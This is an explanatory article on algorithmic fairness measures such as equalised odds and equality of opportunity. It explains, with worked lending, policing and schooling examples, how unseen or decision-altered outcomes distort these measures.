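# Fairness measures when decisions hide or change the outcomes they predict

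## What do equalised odds and equality of opportunity measure?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions, and the decisions people base on them, treat individuals and groups fairly. Much of the work is statistical and compares rates across groups defined by, for instance, race or sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two well-known comparisons of this kind, equalised odds and equality of opportunity, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Both compare rates of mistakes, such as a lender turning away someone who would have repaid. Counting mistakes requires knowing both what the decision-maker did and how things turned out for each person, but a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

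In lending, for example, the decision D is 1 if the lender approves an application and 0 if it refuses. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. Statisticians call the two-by-two table of decisions against outcomes a confusion matrix.

| | Repays (Y = 1) | Defaults (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (D = 1) | True positive (TP): a good loan made | False positive (FP): a bad loan made |
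| Refused (D = 0) | False negative (FN): a good loan missed | True negative (TN): a bad loan avoided |

In the bottom row, "repays" must mean "would have repaid", since there is no loan to repay. The labels also depend on which outcome counts as 1. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning that credit models often treat default as the "positive" class, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative and causes a lot of confusion.

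Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from group a, and that 800 of these people would repay. It approves 640 of the 800, along with 60 of the 200 who would default. Three rates describe its performance:

- The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of people who would repay whom the lender approves: 640 / 800, or 80%.
- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of people who would default whom the lender approves: 60 / 200, or 30%.
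- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of approved applicants who repay: 640 / 700, or about 91%.

Most statistical definitions of fairness require a rate of this kind to be the same in every group. Four of them are given below, where A is the applicant's group and P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability of approval among members of group a.

- Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). The lender approves the same share of each group, on the idea that all groups have an equal claim to credit.
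- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b). Precision is equal, so an approval is equally good evidence of repayment whichever group the borrower belongs to.
- Equality of opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). The true positive rate is equal, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.
- Equalised odds: P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0. The true and false positive rates are both equal, so people who would behave alike as borrowers face the same odds of becoming one.

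The same lender also receives 1,000 applications from group b, where only 500 people would repay. It approves 400 of those 500 and 150 of the others. The true positive rate is again 80% and the false positive rate again 30%, so equalised odds hold. But demographic parity fails, because the lender approves 55% of group b and 70% of group a. Predictive parity also fails, because precision is about 73% in group b and 91% in group a.

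A better model would not generally remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when groups differ in how common the outcome is, an imperfect predictor cannot in general have both equal precision and equal error rates for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that estimate probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

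Both papers took up a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS's error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and the tool's developer replied that it satisfied predictive parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces both positions to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The two sides disagree about whether people are alike when they have the same score or when they go on to do the same thing.

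### The case against demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues offered their measures as replacements for demographic parity, which they, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, considered seriously flawed in two ways. One is that a lender can satisfy it by approving the same percentage of each group, even if it chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in another. This can happen without malice, because a lender with few past customers from some group will have little data on them and will sort them badly. Barocas and colleagues describe a further consequence, using the example of a company that hires at equal rates but picks carelessly in one group. Those recruits do worse, and the group acquires an undeserved poor track record.

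The other objection is that demographic parity can stop a lender with perfect foresight from lending to exactly the people who would repay. If 80% of group a and 50% of group b would repay, this means approving different shares of the two groups. Equalised odds allow that, because the true positive rate would be 100% and the false positive rate zero in both groups. Careless selection in one group, however, tends to give that group a worse pair of rates. Equality of opportunity is a looser version that drops the condition on people who would default, which leaves the lender more room to make money.

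Another argument for equality of opportunity is that it gives lenders an incentive to collect better data. A profit-seeking lender may not bother to learn which members of a small group are good risks, and may refuse most of them. Under equality of opportunity, it must approve the same share of that group's repayers as of any other group's. If it can't identify them, it has to accept more defaulters too. The lender then bears the cost of its ignorance and, unlike the applicants, can pay for better data.

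Critics reply that when groups repay at different rates, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, and that equalising them makes predictions worse for some group than they need to be. Barocas and colleagues answer that unequal error rates at least raise the question of who bears the burden of mistakes, particularly when it falls on a historically disadvantaged group. They concede that the outcome may itself reflect past injustice and so be a poor stand-in for merit, but add that this worry applies just as much to training a model on that outcome.

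### Adjusting a score

Hardt and colleagues propose a repair that changes only the lender's threshold and leaves its model alone. Most lenders give applicants a score and approve everyone above some threshold. If a lender gradually lowers the threshold for one group, at first it approves nobody, and the true and false positive rates are both zero. By the end it approves everybody, and both rates are 100%. Plotting the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis for every threshold gives an ROC curve. Each group has its own curve, which is higher the better the score separates repayers from defaulters in that group.

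For equality of opportunity, the lender picks a true positive rate, say 80%, and finds the threshold on each group's curve that gives that rate. One fixed threshold per group is enough, and the lender can search for the common rate that costs it least.

Equalised odds are harder to achieve because both rates have to match. With one threshold per group, this requires a point that lies on every group's curve, and the curves may meet only at the useless ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. The lender can instead use two thresholds for a group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and approving people in between at random with a fixed probability. Randomising lets the lender reach points below a group's curve, but not above it. The best pair of rates available to all groups therefore lies on whichever curve is lowest at that point, so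 the rates for every group are limited by the group whose repayment the score predicts worst.

A common objection, as Barocas and colleagues note, is that setting different thresholds for different groups openly uses group membership. To draw the curves, the lender also needs to know how many people in each group repay at each score, including scores too low for a loan.

### The credit-score example

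Hardt and colleagues tried the method on American credit scores from 2003 (TransRisk scores, sold by the credit bureau TransUnion) for four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and Black. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so it loses about four and a half times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. The 82% corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. They worked out the most profitable thresholds under each of five rules.

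| Rule | What the thresholds must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group gets its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | Be the same for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | Approve the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Approve the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in each group | 80.2% |
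| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, Black people who would not default found it markedly harder to qualify for loans than other non-defaulters did. Demographic parity reversed the pattern. Equality of opportunity removed the gap and reduced profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the loss under demographic parity. Equalised odds reduced profit by 19.8%, because the score predicts default best for white people and the lender is no longer allowed to take advantage of that. Equalised odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

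The table requires a count of people who fell below a threshold and would have repaid. The example can supply one because its data cover each person's accounts of every type, new and existing, with any lender in the credit bureau's files. The data come from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which describes a random sample of 301,536 people with TransUnion credit records in June 2003. The Board checked their records again in December 2004 and classed a person as "bad" if any account had gone seriously wrong, or if a new collection or public record had appeared.

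The lender in the example is imaginary, so it never refused anybody. The people it would have turned away were already borrowing from other lenders, and the bureau recorded whether they repaid. Someone who scored 580 and made every payment therefore counts as a false negative.

This works well as an illustration, but it replaces default on the loan a person has just applied for with falling behind on any account, which is much more common. The Federal Reserve Board found that 28% of people were bad on the any-account measure, while only 3.4% of new accounts went bad, excluding types of account that tend to enter the files only after trouble starts. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that, at a score of 620, an 18% chance of default on some account corresponds to a roughly 2% chance of default on an individual new loan. They say they chose the broader measure because its higher default rate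 shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

The data also leave people out. The sample contained 301,536 credit records, which Hardt and colleagues describe as scores, but about a fifth of those people had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. The Federal Reserve Board reported that Black people, the young and residents of poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to have one. Barocas and colleagues later counted 174,047 people in the four groups with both a score and an outcome, 133,165 of them white. Someone every lender had refused would have no loan account for the bureau to track.

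Hardt and colleagues treat a violation of their measures as a reason to investigate a lender further, not as proof of anything by itself. They construct two cases with identical figures for score, group and outcome. In one, the score uses group membership itself, or a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only something like wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Many people would judge these cases differently, but any measure built from only score, group and outcome gives the same result for both.

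They also state that whoever applies the measures must have access to observed outcomes. They point out that supervised learning, which trains a model on past cases with known results, has the same requirement. They take its broad success as a sign that many applications meet this requirement, but grant that reliable outcomes are not always available. That success is less reassuring for lending, because a lender can train a serviceable model on the loans it has made and still have no way to fill in the bottom row of the table.

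## Which outcomes does a lender never see, and what does that do to the two measures?

A lender eventually learns whether the applicants it approved repay, but it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. It can therefore fill in the confusion matrix's row for approved applicants, but only the total of the row for refused applicants.

| | Repays (Y = 1) | Defaults (Y = 0) | Total |
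|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (D = 1) | TP: known | FP: known | TP + FP: known |
| Refused (D = 0) | FN: unknown | TN: unknown | FN + TN: known |

The lender can check demographic parity, which needs only the totals, and predictive parity, which needs only the top row. But the true positive rate divides by TP + FN, and the false positive rate by FP + TN. Each sum includes a number from the bottom row, so the lender can't compute either rate and therefore can't check equality of opportunity or equalised odds.

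Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) named this kind of data in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determined which cases have one. The paper's example was bail, where a judge has to release a defendant for the court to learn whether that person would fail to appear. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive well beyond criminal justice, especially where organisations screen people in or out. An employer, for instance, never learns how well rejected applicants would have performed.

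In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls running into the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. Human loan officers had made the past decisions. When the officers had approved someone the model would have turned down, D'Amour could look up whether that person defaulted, but there was no such record for people the officers had turned down and the model would have approved.

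The two kinds of mistake also affect different people. D'Amour's point, restated with repayment coded as 1 instead of default, is that lenders can see false positives, which mostly cost them money, but can't see false negatives, which mostly hurt applicants. A lender therefore has good records of its own losses but none of the harm to applicants it wrongly rejects.

Lenders also have to wait for the outcomes they do see. Mougan Navarro (2025) notes in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that measures such as equality of opportunity are extremely hard and often impossible to estimate before true outcomes arrive. Waiting until the loans end solves this problem for approved applicants, but not for refused applicants, whose outcomes never arrive.

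Selective labels affect the model as well as any later check on it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such data estimates something narrower than its users want to know. A lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay, but a model trained on its past loans estimates whether an applicant would repay given that a loan officer has already judged them a good risk.

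### Identical records, different error rates

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In each group it approves 500 people, of whom 450 repay and 50 default. The people it refuses in the two groups would have repaid at different rates, but the lender cannot know this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid (TP) | 450 | 450 |
| Approved, defaulted (FP) | 50 | 50 |
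| Refused | 500 | 500 |
| Refused, would have repaid (FN; hidden) | 100 | 300 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (TN; hidden) | 400 | 200 |
| True positive rate (hidden) | 450 / 550 = 82% | 450 / 750 = 60% |
| False positive rate (hidden) | 50 / 450 = 11% | 50 / 250 = 20% |

The lender sees only the first three rows, which are the same for both groups. The approval rate is 50% and precision is 90% in each group, so demographic parity and predictive parity both hold exactly. But a person who would repay has an 82% chance of a loan in group A and a 60% chance in group B, while a person who would default has an 11% chance in group A and a 20% chance in group B.

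This is the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates that Chouldechova described. In group A, 55% of applicants would repay, compared with 75% in group B. But the lender can't see those figures either, so it doesn't know that her result applies.

How far off could the lender be? Let u be the number of refused applicants in a group who would have repaid. It can be anything from 0 to 500, and the two rates are:

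- True positive rate = 450 / (450 + u)
- False positive rate = 50 / (50 + 500 − u) = 50 / (550 − u)

If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, u is 0, the true positive rate is 100%, and the false positive rate is 50 / 550, or 9%. If all of them would have repaid, u is 500, the true positive rate is 450 / 950, or 47%, and the false positive rate is 100%. The records are also consistent with every value of u in between. This is true of each group separately, so the two groups' true positive rates could differ by as much as 53 percentage points in either direction.

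The bounds are wide, but each group has only one unknown, u, which determines both rates. A larger u lowers the true positive rate and raises the false positive rate, so a lender that missed many good borrowers can't also have been good at screening out bad ones. In this example, the approved applicants look the same in both groups, so equality of opportunity holds only if u is also the same in both, and then equalised odds holds too.

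A lender might assume that the people it refused would have repaid less often than those it approved, but this barely narrows the range of possible true positive rates. Under that assumption, at most 90% of the refused applicants would have repaid, so u is at most 450. The highest possible false positive rate falls from 100% to 50%, but the lowest possible true positive rate rises only from 47% to 50%. The two groups' actual true positive rates, 82% and 60%, are well inside the remaining range. The assumption is also least reliable when a fairness check matters most, because a prejudiced lender may well refuse people who are better risks than some of those it approves.

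The ranges for a real lender can be wider. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, used 372,346 personal loan applications submitted to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The applicants who didn't get a loan include people who declined the bank's offer and people it refused. If a loan counts as good when it doesn't default within five months, the same arithmetic gives a true positive rate between 33% and 100% and a false positive rate between 1% and 100%.

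Assumptions about the people without loans narrow the true positive rate more than the false positive rate. If between 2% and 20% of them would have defaulted, the true positive rate must be between 33% and 38%, but the false positive rate could be anything from 5% to 33%. When nearly everyone would repay, the true positive rate must be close to the overall approval rate. The false positive rate depends on a small number of defaulters, most of whom may be among the people without loans. For a lender like this, equality of opportunity may be much easier to assess than equalised odds, although a period longer than five months would include more defaults and make equality of opportunity harder to assess.

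The 2% and 20% are invented, and the bank's records on loan outcomes don't confirm them. Rambachan and colleagues narrow their ranges more carefully, by limiting how much the default rate may differ between people with and without loans whose records look alike, but the analyst still has to choose the limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) has the same problem with the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If the decision-maker may have used information missing from the records, the paper can only bound the trade-off. Determining it exactly requires assuming that the records contain everything relevant and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected.

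The arithmetic is also based on the assumption that a refusal only hides whether an applicant would have repaid, and that the lender's decision doesn't itself change the outcome.

### A check that always passes

If a lender leaves out refused applicants because their outcomes are missing, its true positive rate and false positive rate will always be 100%. False negatives and true negatives are all people the lender refused, so a sample of approved applicants contains neither. In the example, the true positive rate is 450 / (450 + 0) and the false positive rate is 50 / (50 + 0), so both are 100% in both groups.

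The gap between the groups is therefore zero, and the lender passes. It would have passed no matter how it chose its borrowers, as long as each group had at least one who repaid and one who defaulted. If it had approved only two people from group B, one who repaid and one who defaulted, both figures for that group would still be 100%. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove the general version of this result for equality of opportunity in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. An analyst would probably be suspicious of a true positive rate of exactly 100%, but would not see it if they looked only at the gap between groups.

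Medical researchers call a milder form of this mistake verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

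Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 91% of cancers (50 of 55) and cleared 58% of healthy people (35 of 60). Suppose these people were typical of everyone with the same scan result. Then about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans would have cancer, as would 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan would catch only 57% of all cancers but clear 91% of all healthy people. Counting only people who had biopsies would therefore make the scan seem much better at finding cancer than it is, and much worse at clearing healthy people.

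The doctors can make that correction because they biopsied 40 people with normal scans. If they had biopsied none, the scan would have appeared to catch every cancer and to clear no healthy people. A lender is in that position because it doesn't normally lend to a sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.

### Testing a new model on an old lender's borrowers

In practice, people are more likely to test a new model on borrowers approved under an older policy. The lender knows whether these borrowers repaid, so it can count false negatives among those the new model would refuse. The true positive rate is then no longer 100% by construction, and the exercise looks like a proper test.

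*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) applies equality of opportunity to an open sample of consumer loans and compares how well a model predicts default for people with different incomes. It treats default as the positive class, so its true positive rate is the share of defaulters the model correctly identifies. Part of its analysis uses each loan's initial interest rate. Applicants who never got a loan have no such rate, so the comparison appears to cover only borrowers.

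Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova observed in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) that most methods for making predictions fair could not handle selective labels. Someone who used these methods on past loans would make the model fair to past borrowers and hope it was also fair to applicants.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, showed when that hope fails. They considered a lender that sets a separate threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues propose, so that true positive rates are equal among past borrowers. Residual unfairness is the gap in true positive rates that remains between groups when the lender uses these thresholds for all applicants.

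Suppose the lender builds a new model for the same two groups and chooses thresholds so that, in each group, it approves 80% of the 450 people known to have repaid, or 360 people. The approval rates are equal, so the model passes the check. But the old policy also refused some people who would have repaid, 100 in group A and 300 in group B. They tend to have lower scores, which is why the old policy refused them, so the new model approves a smaller share of them. Say it approves 40% of them in each group, or 40 people in group A and 120 in group B.

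| People who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by old policy | 450, of whom new model approves 360 (80%) | 450, of whom new model approves 360 (80%) |
| Refused by old policy | 100, of whom new model approves 40 (40%) | 300, of whom new model approves 120 (40%) |
| Total | 550, of whom new model approves 400 (73%) | 750, of whom new model approves 480 (64%) |

The new model treats each row the same way in both groups but still has a nine-point gap. The old policy rejected more of the good borrowers in group B, so past borrowers represent that group less well.

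Kallus and Zhou's first result generalizes this. A group's drop is its true positive rate among past borrowers minus its true positive rate among all applicants. In the example, the drop is 80 − 73 = 7 points for group A and 80 − 64 = 16 points for group B. Since the rates among past borrowers are equal by design, the gap among all applicants equals the difference between the drops, and the group with the larger drop bears the residual unfairness.

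Kallus and Zhou explain that a group's drop is large when the old policy lent almost only to its high scorers. Suppose the old policy lent to many creditworthy applicants in group A, including plenty with mediocre scores, but almost only to high scorers in group B. A threshold that catches 80% of group B's creditworthy borrowers is then too high for the rest of the group's creditworthy applicants. Kallus and Zhou call the old policy's different treatment of the two groups "disparate benefit of the doubt".

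Kallus and Zhou give a strong and a weak version of the condition. In the strong version, people in group A who are known to have repaid have lower scores overall than everyone in group A who would repay, while in group B the known repayers have higher scores overall than everyone who would repay. Equalising the true positive rates among past borrowers then never favours group B, and it harms group B for at least one choice of rate. Kallus and Zhou concede that the strong version is often unrealistic. A sensible lender picks people with higher scores in every group, so the known repayers in both groups would have higher scores than everyone who would repay.

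The weak version allows for that. It requires only that group B's drop be larger than group A's for every pair of thresholds, one for each group, within some range. Any such pair that equalises the rates among past borrowers will then disadvantage group B. The same argument applies to people who would default, so equalised odds can fail in either of its two parts.

### Two credit examples

To illustrate the weak condition, Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half of them in an underprivileged group. Each applicant has two characteristics, the number of bank accounts and the number of missed payments. People in the underprivileged group have fewer accounts and more missed payments on average. Both characteristics predict repayment in both groups, although the number of accounts is slightly more informative in the underprivileged group. The old lender approves each person with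 a probability equal to their actual chance of repaying. The simulation then hides the outcomes of everyone the lender refused.

By these formulas, the old lender approves about two-thirds of the privileged group and about a third of the underprivileged group. Kallus and Zhou then equalised the true positive rates among its borrowers and compared the result with the full simulated population, whose outcomes they knew. When the equalised rate was between 58% and 95%, people who would repay had a lower chance of approval if they were in the underprivileged group. For any threshold in the privileged group, the matching threshold for the underprivileged group was higher than it should have been.

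In this simulation, the old lender gives each applicant a loan with a probability equal to their chance of repaying, so it isn't prejudiced in any ordinary sense. The unfairness comes from using the old lender's borrowers to represent all applicants.

Which group is harmed depends on how the old policy chose people. Kallus and Zhou also took real data on credit card holders, whose repayment was known, and compared people below the median age of about 32 with those above it. They hid the outcomes of the tenth of people with the lowest incomes, to imitate an extra round of screening. Over a range of thresholds, equalising the rates among the rest then disadvantaged the young, who tended to have lower incomes. When they instead hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependant, equalising the rates disadvantaged the older group. A lender therefore can't predict which group will be harmed just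 from knowing which is generally worse off.

The problem disappears if the old policy looked only at group membership, for example by approving 80% of group A and 20% of group B by lottery. Its borrowers are then a random sample of each group's applicants. The sample from group B is smaller but still representative, so equalising the rates among borrowers also equalises them among all applicants. Real lenders look at income, credit history and much else, so this result is of little practical use.

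A lender can't confirm the conditions for these results from its borrowers alone, because the drop depends on people it refused. If it kept the refused applications, it can estimate the drop by giving more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants. To use this method, Kallus and Zhou have to assume that the old decisions depended only on recorded characteristics, so that a borrower and a refused applicant with the same file are equally likely to repay. They point out that this assumption can fail in lending, for example when applicants with good prospects take a loan from a competitor and drop out of the data.

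### The New York police stops

Kallus and Zhou's main test on real data used records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme. Under the programme, police officers could stop people in public on reasonable suspicion, question them and sometimes search them. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and around 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. Officers filed a report on each stop, but none on people they didn't stop.

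Kallus and Zhou imagined a city that uses these reports to build a model for deciding whom to stop and search for weapons. They trained the model on stops of people whom officers suspected of carrying a weapon illegally. The good outcome, like repayment in lending, is innocence, meaning that a search would find no weapon. A false negative is an innocent person whom the model targets. Kallus and Zhou adjusted the model to equalise the rates in the stop data, once for equality of opportunity and once for equalised odds, and then estimated the rates for the city's population.

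| Share of innocent people targeted | Equality of opportunity: stop data | Equality of opportunity: city | Equalised odds: stop data | Equalised odds: city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

With equality of opportunity, the model wrongly targets 11% of innocent people in every group in the stop data. In the city, the figure is still 11% for white people but between 14% and 20% for everyone else. Equalised odds reduces these differences but doesn't remove them, and the share of armed people the model misses also differs between groups. In the stop data, the model misses 20% of people carrying a weapon in every group, while in the city it misses 22% of white people who carry one and only 12% of white Hispanic people.

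The city figures are estimates that depend on strong assumptions. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match the number of people of each race living in each police precinct, which they took from the 2010 American Community Survey. This corrects for heavier policing of some neighbourhoods and groups. They assumed that in every other respect, including 30 indicators of why an officer was suspicious, the people police stopped were typical of residents of the same race in the same precinct. That is hard to believe for the suspicion indicators, because officers chose whom to stop and many residents would never have given them any grounds for suspicion.

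They also assumed that two people with the same recorded characteristics were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, whether or not an officer stopped them. They capped the weights at 10 to keep a few unusual stops from dominating the results, but the cap limits how far the correction can go for people whom police rarely stopped. The study, published in 2018, is good evidence that a model can pass the test on the recorded cases and fail it elsewhere, but its estimates of the exact size of the gaps are less reliable.

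A lender usually has the applications of the people it refused, so it knows their incomes and credit histories and lacks only their outcomes. This is one advantage it has over the police, who have to guess from a census who is missing from their records.

### When the old decision-maker knew more than the file shows

Kallus and Zhou summarise their finding as "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, found that selective labels can have the opposite effect if the previous decision-maker used information missing from the records.

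Suppose loan officers interview applicants as well as reading their files. In both group A and group B, half the people with a certain file interview well and have a 90% chance of repaying, and the other half interview poorly and have a 60% chance, so the average is 75%. The officers approve everyone with this file from group A. They are prejudiced against group B and demand a higher chance of repayment, so they approve only the people from group B who interview well. In the lender's records, people with this file therefore repay 75% of the time in group A and 90% of the time in group B.

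A model trained on these records will score group B higher than group A, although the two are equally good risks. The more harshly the officers treated group B, the more exceptional the people they approved from it, and the more the model favours the group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. As the scores for group B rise, they increasingly overstate how often its members would repay.

Rambachan and Roth also illustrated this with New York stop data from 2008 to 2013. They took stops in which police had searched someone and pretended that some of the searches hadn't happened, varying how biased the remaining ones were against Black people. Like the interview, the officers' stated reasons for each stop influenced which searches remained, but the model couldn't use them. As the simulated police became more biased, fewer Black people had risk scores in the top half.

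The effect depends on what the model learns to predict. If the lender trains it to imitate the officers' decisions, or fills in every missing outcome as a default, the model reproduces the officers' prejudice. The effect can also vanish or change direction if the model can't use group membership or infer it from other characteristics. Rambachan and Roth studied models with no fairness adjustment, so their results don't show that equalising error rates among borrowers would be safe.

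The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about past decisions. Kallus and Zhou's analysis fits a lender whose past approvals came from an automated scorecard, since every input to the decision is on file. Rambachan and Roth's fits one that relied on loan officers' impressions. Many lenders have used both, and may not know which way their records are biased.

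## What changes when the decision alters the outcome instead of only hiding it?

Refusing a loan hides whether the applicant would have repaid it, but other decisions change the outcome itself. A court that detains a defendant before trial stops that person from reoffending in the meantime, and a school that gives a struggling student a tutor may turn a fail into a pass. The records can then contain an outcome for everybody and still give misleading error rates.

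Courts, police forces and schools mostly use tools that predict bad outcomes, so in the examples about them below, Y = 1 means the bad outcome. A true positive is someone the tool flagged who later had that outcome, and a false positive is someone it flagged who didn't.

### Four effects on the confusion matrix

| What the decision does to the outcome | Example | Effect on the confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
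| Hides it | A lender refuses a loan | The row for refused applicants has a total but no breakdown |
| Prevents it | A court detains a defendant, who then can't reoffend | Everyone the tool flagged and the court detained counts as a false positive |
| Changes its probability | A lender charges more interest, a school provides a tutor, or a child-welfare agency investigates a family | Some people move from one outcome column to the other |
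| Determines where anyone looks for it | Police patrol some streets and not others | Unrecorded crimes on the other streets turn false negatives into true negatives |

Suppose a tool flags 30 of 100 defendants as likely to reoffend. If the court released everyone, 20 of those 30 would reoffend, and so would 10 of the other 70. The tool would have flagged 20 of the 30 people who reoffend, a true positive rate of 67%, and 10 of the 70 who don't, a false positive rate of 14%. Now suppose the court instead detains the 30 flagged defendants and releases the rest. Nobody in detention reoffends, so the records show no true positives, 30 false positives and 10 false negatives. The true positive rate appears to be zero and the false positive rate 30 / 90, or 33%.

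The paper that named selective labels also used bail as its example, but treated a detained defendant's outcome as missing. That fits if an analyst is asking whether the defendant would have reoffended after release, because detention hides the answer. But if the analyst is asking whether the defendant did reoffend, the answer is no, so *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) sets the outcome under detention to 0 for everyone. That 0 looks like any other result, so an analyst could more easily overlook the effect of detention than if the outcome were left blank.

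Patrols cause the opposite error. Suppose there is drug dealing on 20 of a district's 100 streets. A tool flags 20 streets, 10 of them with dealing, and police patrol only those 20. They find the dealing on the 10 flagged streets and never learn about the 10 streets with dealing that the tool missed. The tool's true positive rate is 50%, but it comes out as 100% when calculated from police records.

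One decision can have several of these effects. A patrol may deter some crime on a street, which lowers the recorded count, while recording more of the crime that remains, which raises it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) make a similar distinction for lending in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. Approvals determine which loans enter the data, while the interest rate can change whether a borrower defaults, and both can happen in the same system.

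### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the general phenomenon in machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes or the population it is about. The word comes from the philosophy of language, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. For example, saying "I promise" performs an act instead of describing one.

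Machine learning normally assumes a fixed population and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. If θ stands for a model's settings, they write 𝒟(θ) for the characteristics and outcomes that people have once someone makes decisions with that model. (This 𝒟 isn't the decision D.) They then define performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over people Z drawn from 𝒟(θ)

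Here ℓ is the size of the model's error on one person. Since θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its predictions and the people whose outcomes determine whether those predictions were right.

Their simplest illustration is a biased coin that responds to forecasts. Suppose, using figures that fit their formula, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecast of 70% is then slightly too low, because it raises the chance to 74%. A forecast of 75% is exactly right, because making it raises the chance to 75%. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 83%. Although it is too high, it raises the chance to 77%, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy can therefore gain by making people more predictable,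 whether or not that is good for them.

### A prediction that defeats itself

A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes it less likely to come true. Predictions are often made for this purpose. For example, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate in order to help those students.

In a hypothetical school, 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail a course without tutoring. A perfect predictor flags exactly those 80 students. The school then tutors 20 of the flagged boys and none of the girls, and all 20 boys pass.

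| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, failed (TP) | 20 | 40 |
| Flagged, passed (FP) | 20 | 0 |
| Not flagged, failed (FN) | 0 | 0 |
| Not flagged, passed (TN) | 60 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 20 / 20 = 100% | 40 / 40 = 100% |
| False positive rate | 20 / 80 = 25% | 0 / 60 = 0% |
| Precision | 20 / 40 = 50% | 40 / 40 = 100% |

Equalised odds fail, although the predictor made no mistakes about what would happen without tutoring. The school had expected a pass from 75% of the boys who passed and 100% of the girls who passed. So equality of opportunity fails if passing counts as the positive outcome, but it holds if failing does.

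The boys benefited more from this arrangement, because nobody tutored the girls. But an auditor with only these figures would conclude that the predictor treats boys unfairly, because it wrongly labels a quarter of the successful ones as failures. If the school responded by no longer flagging the 20 boys counted as false positives, the false positive rates would be equal, at zero, but those boys would lose their tutors and fail.

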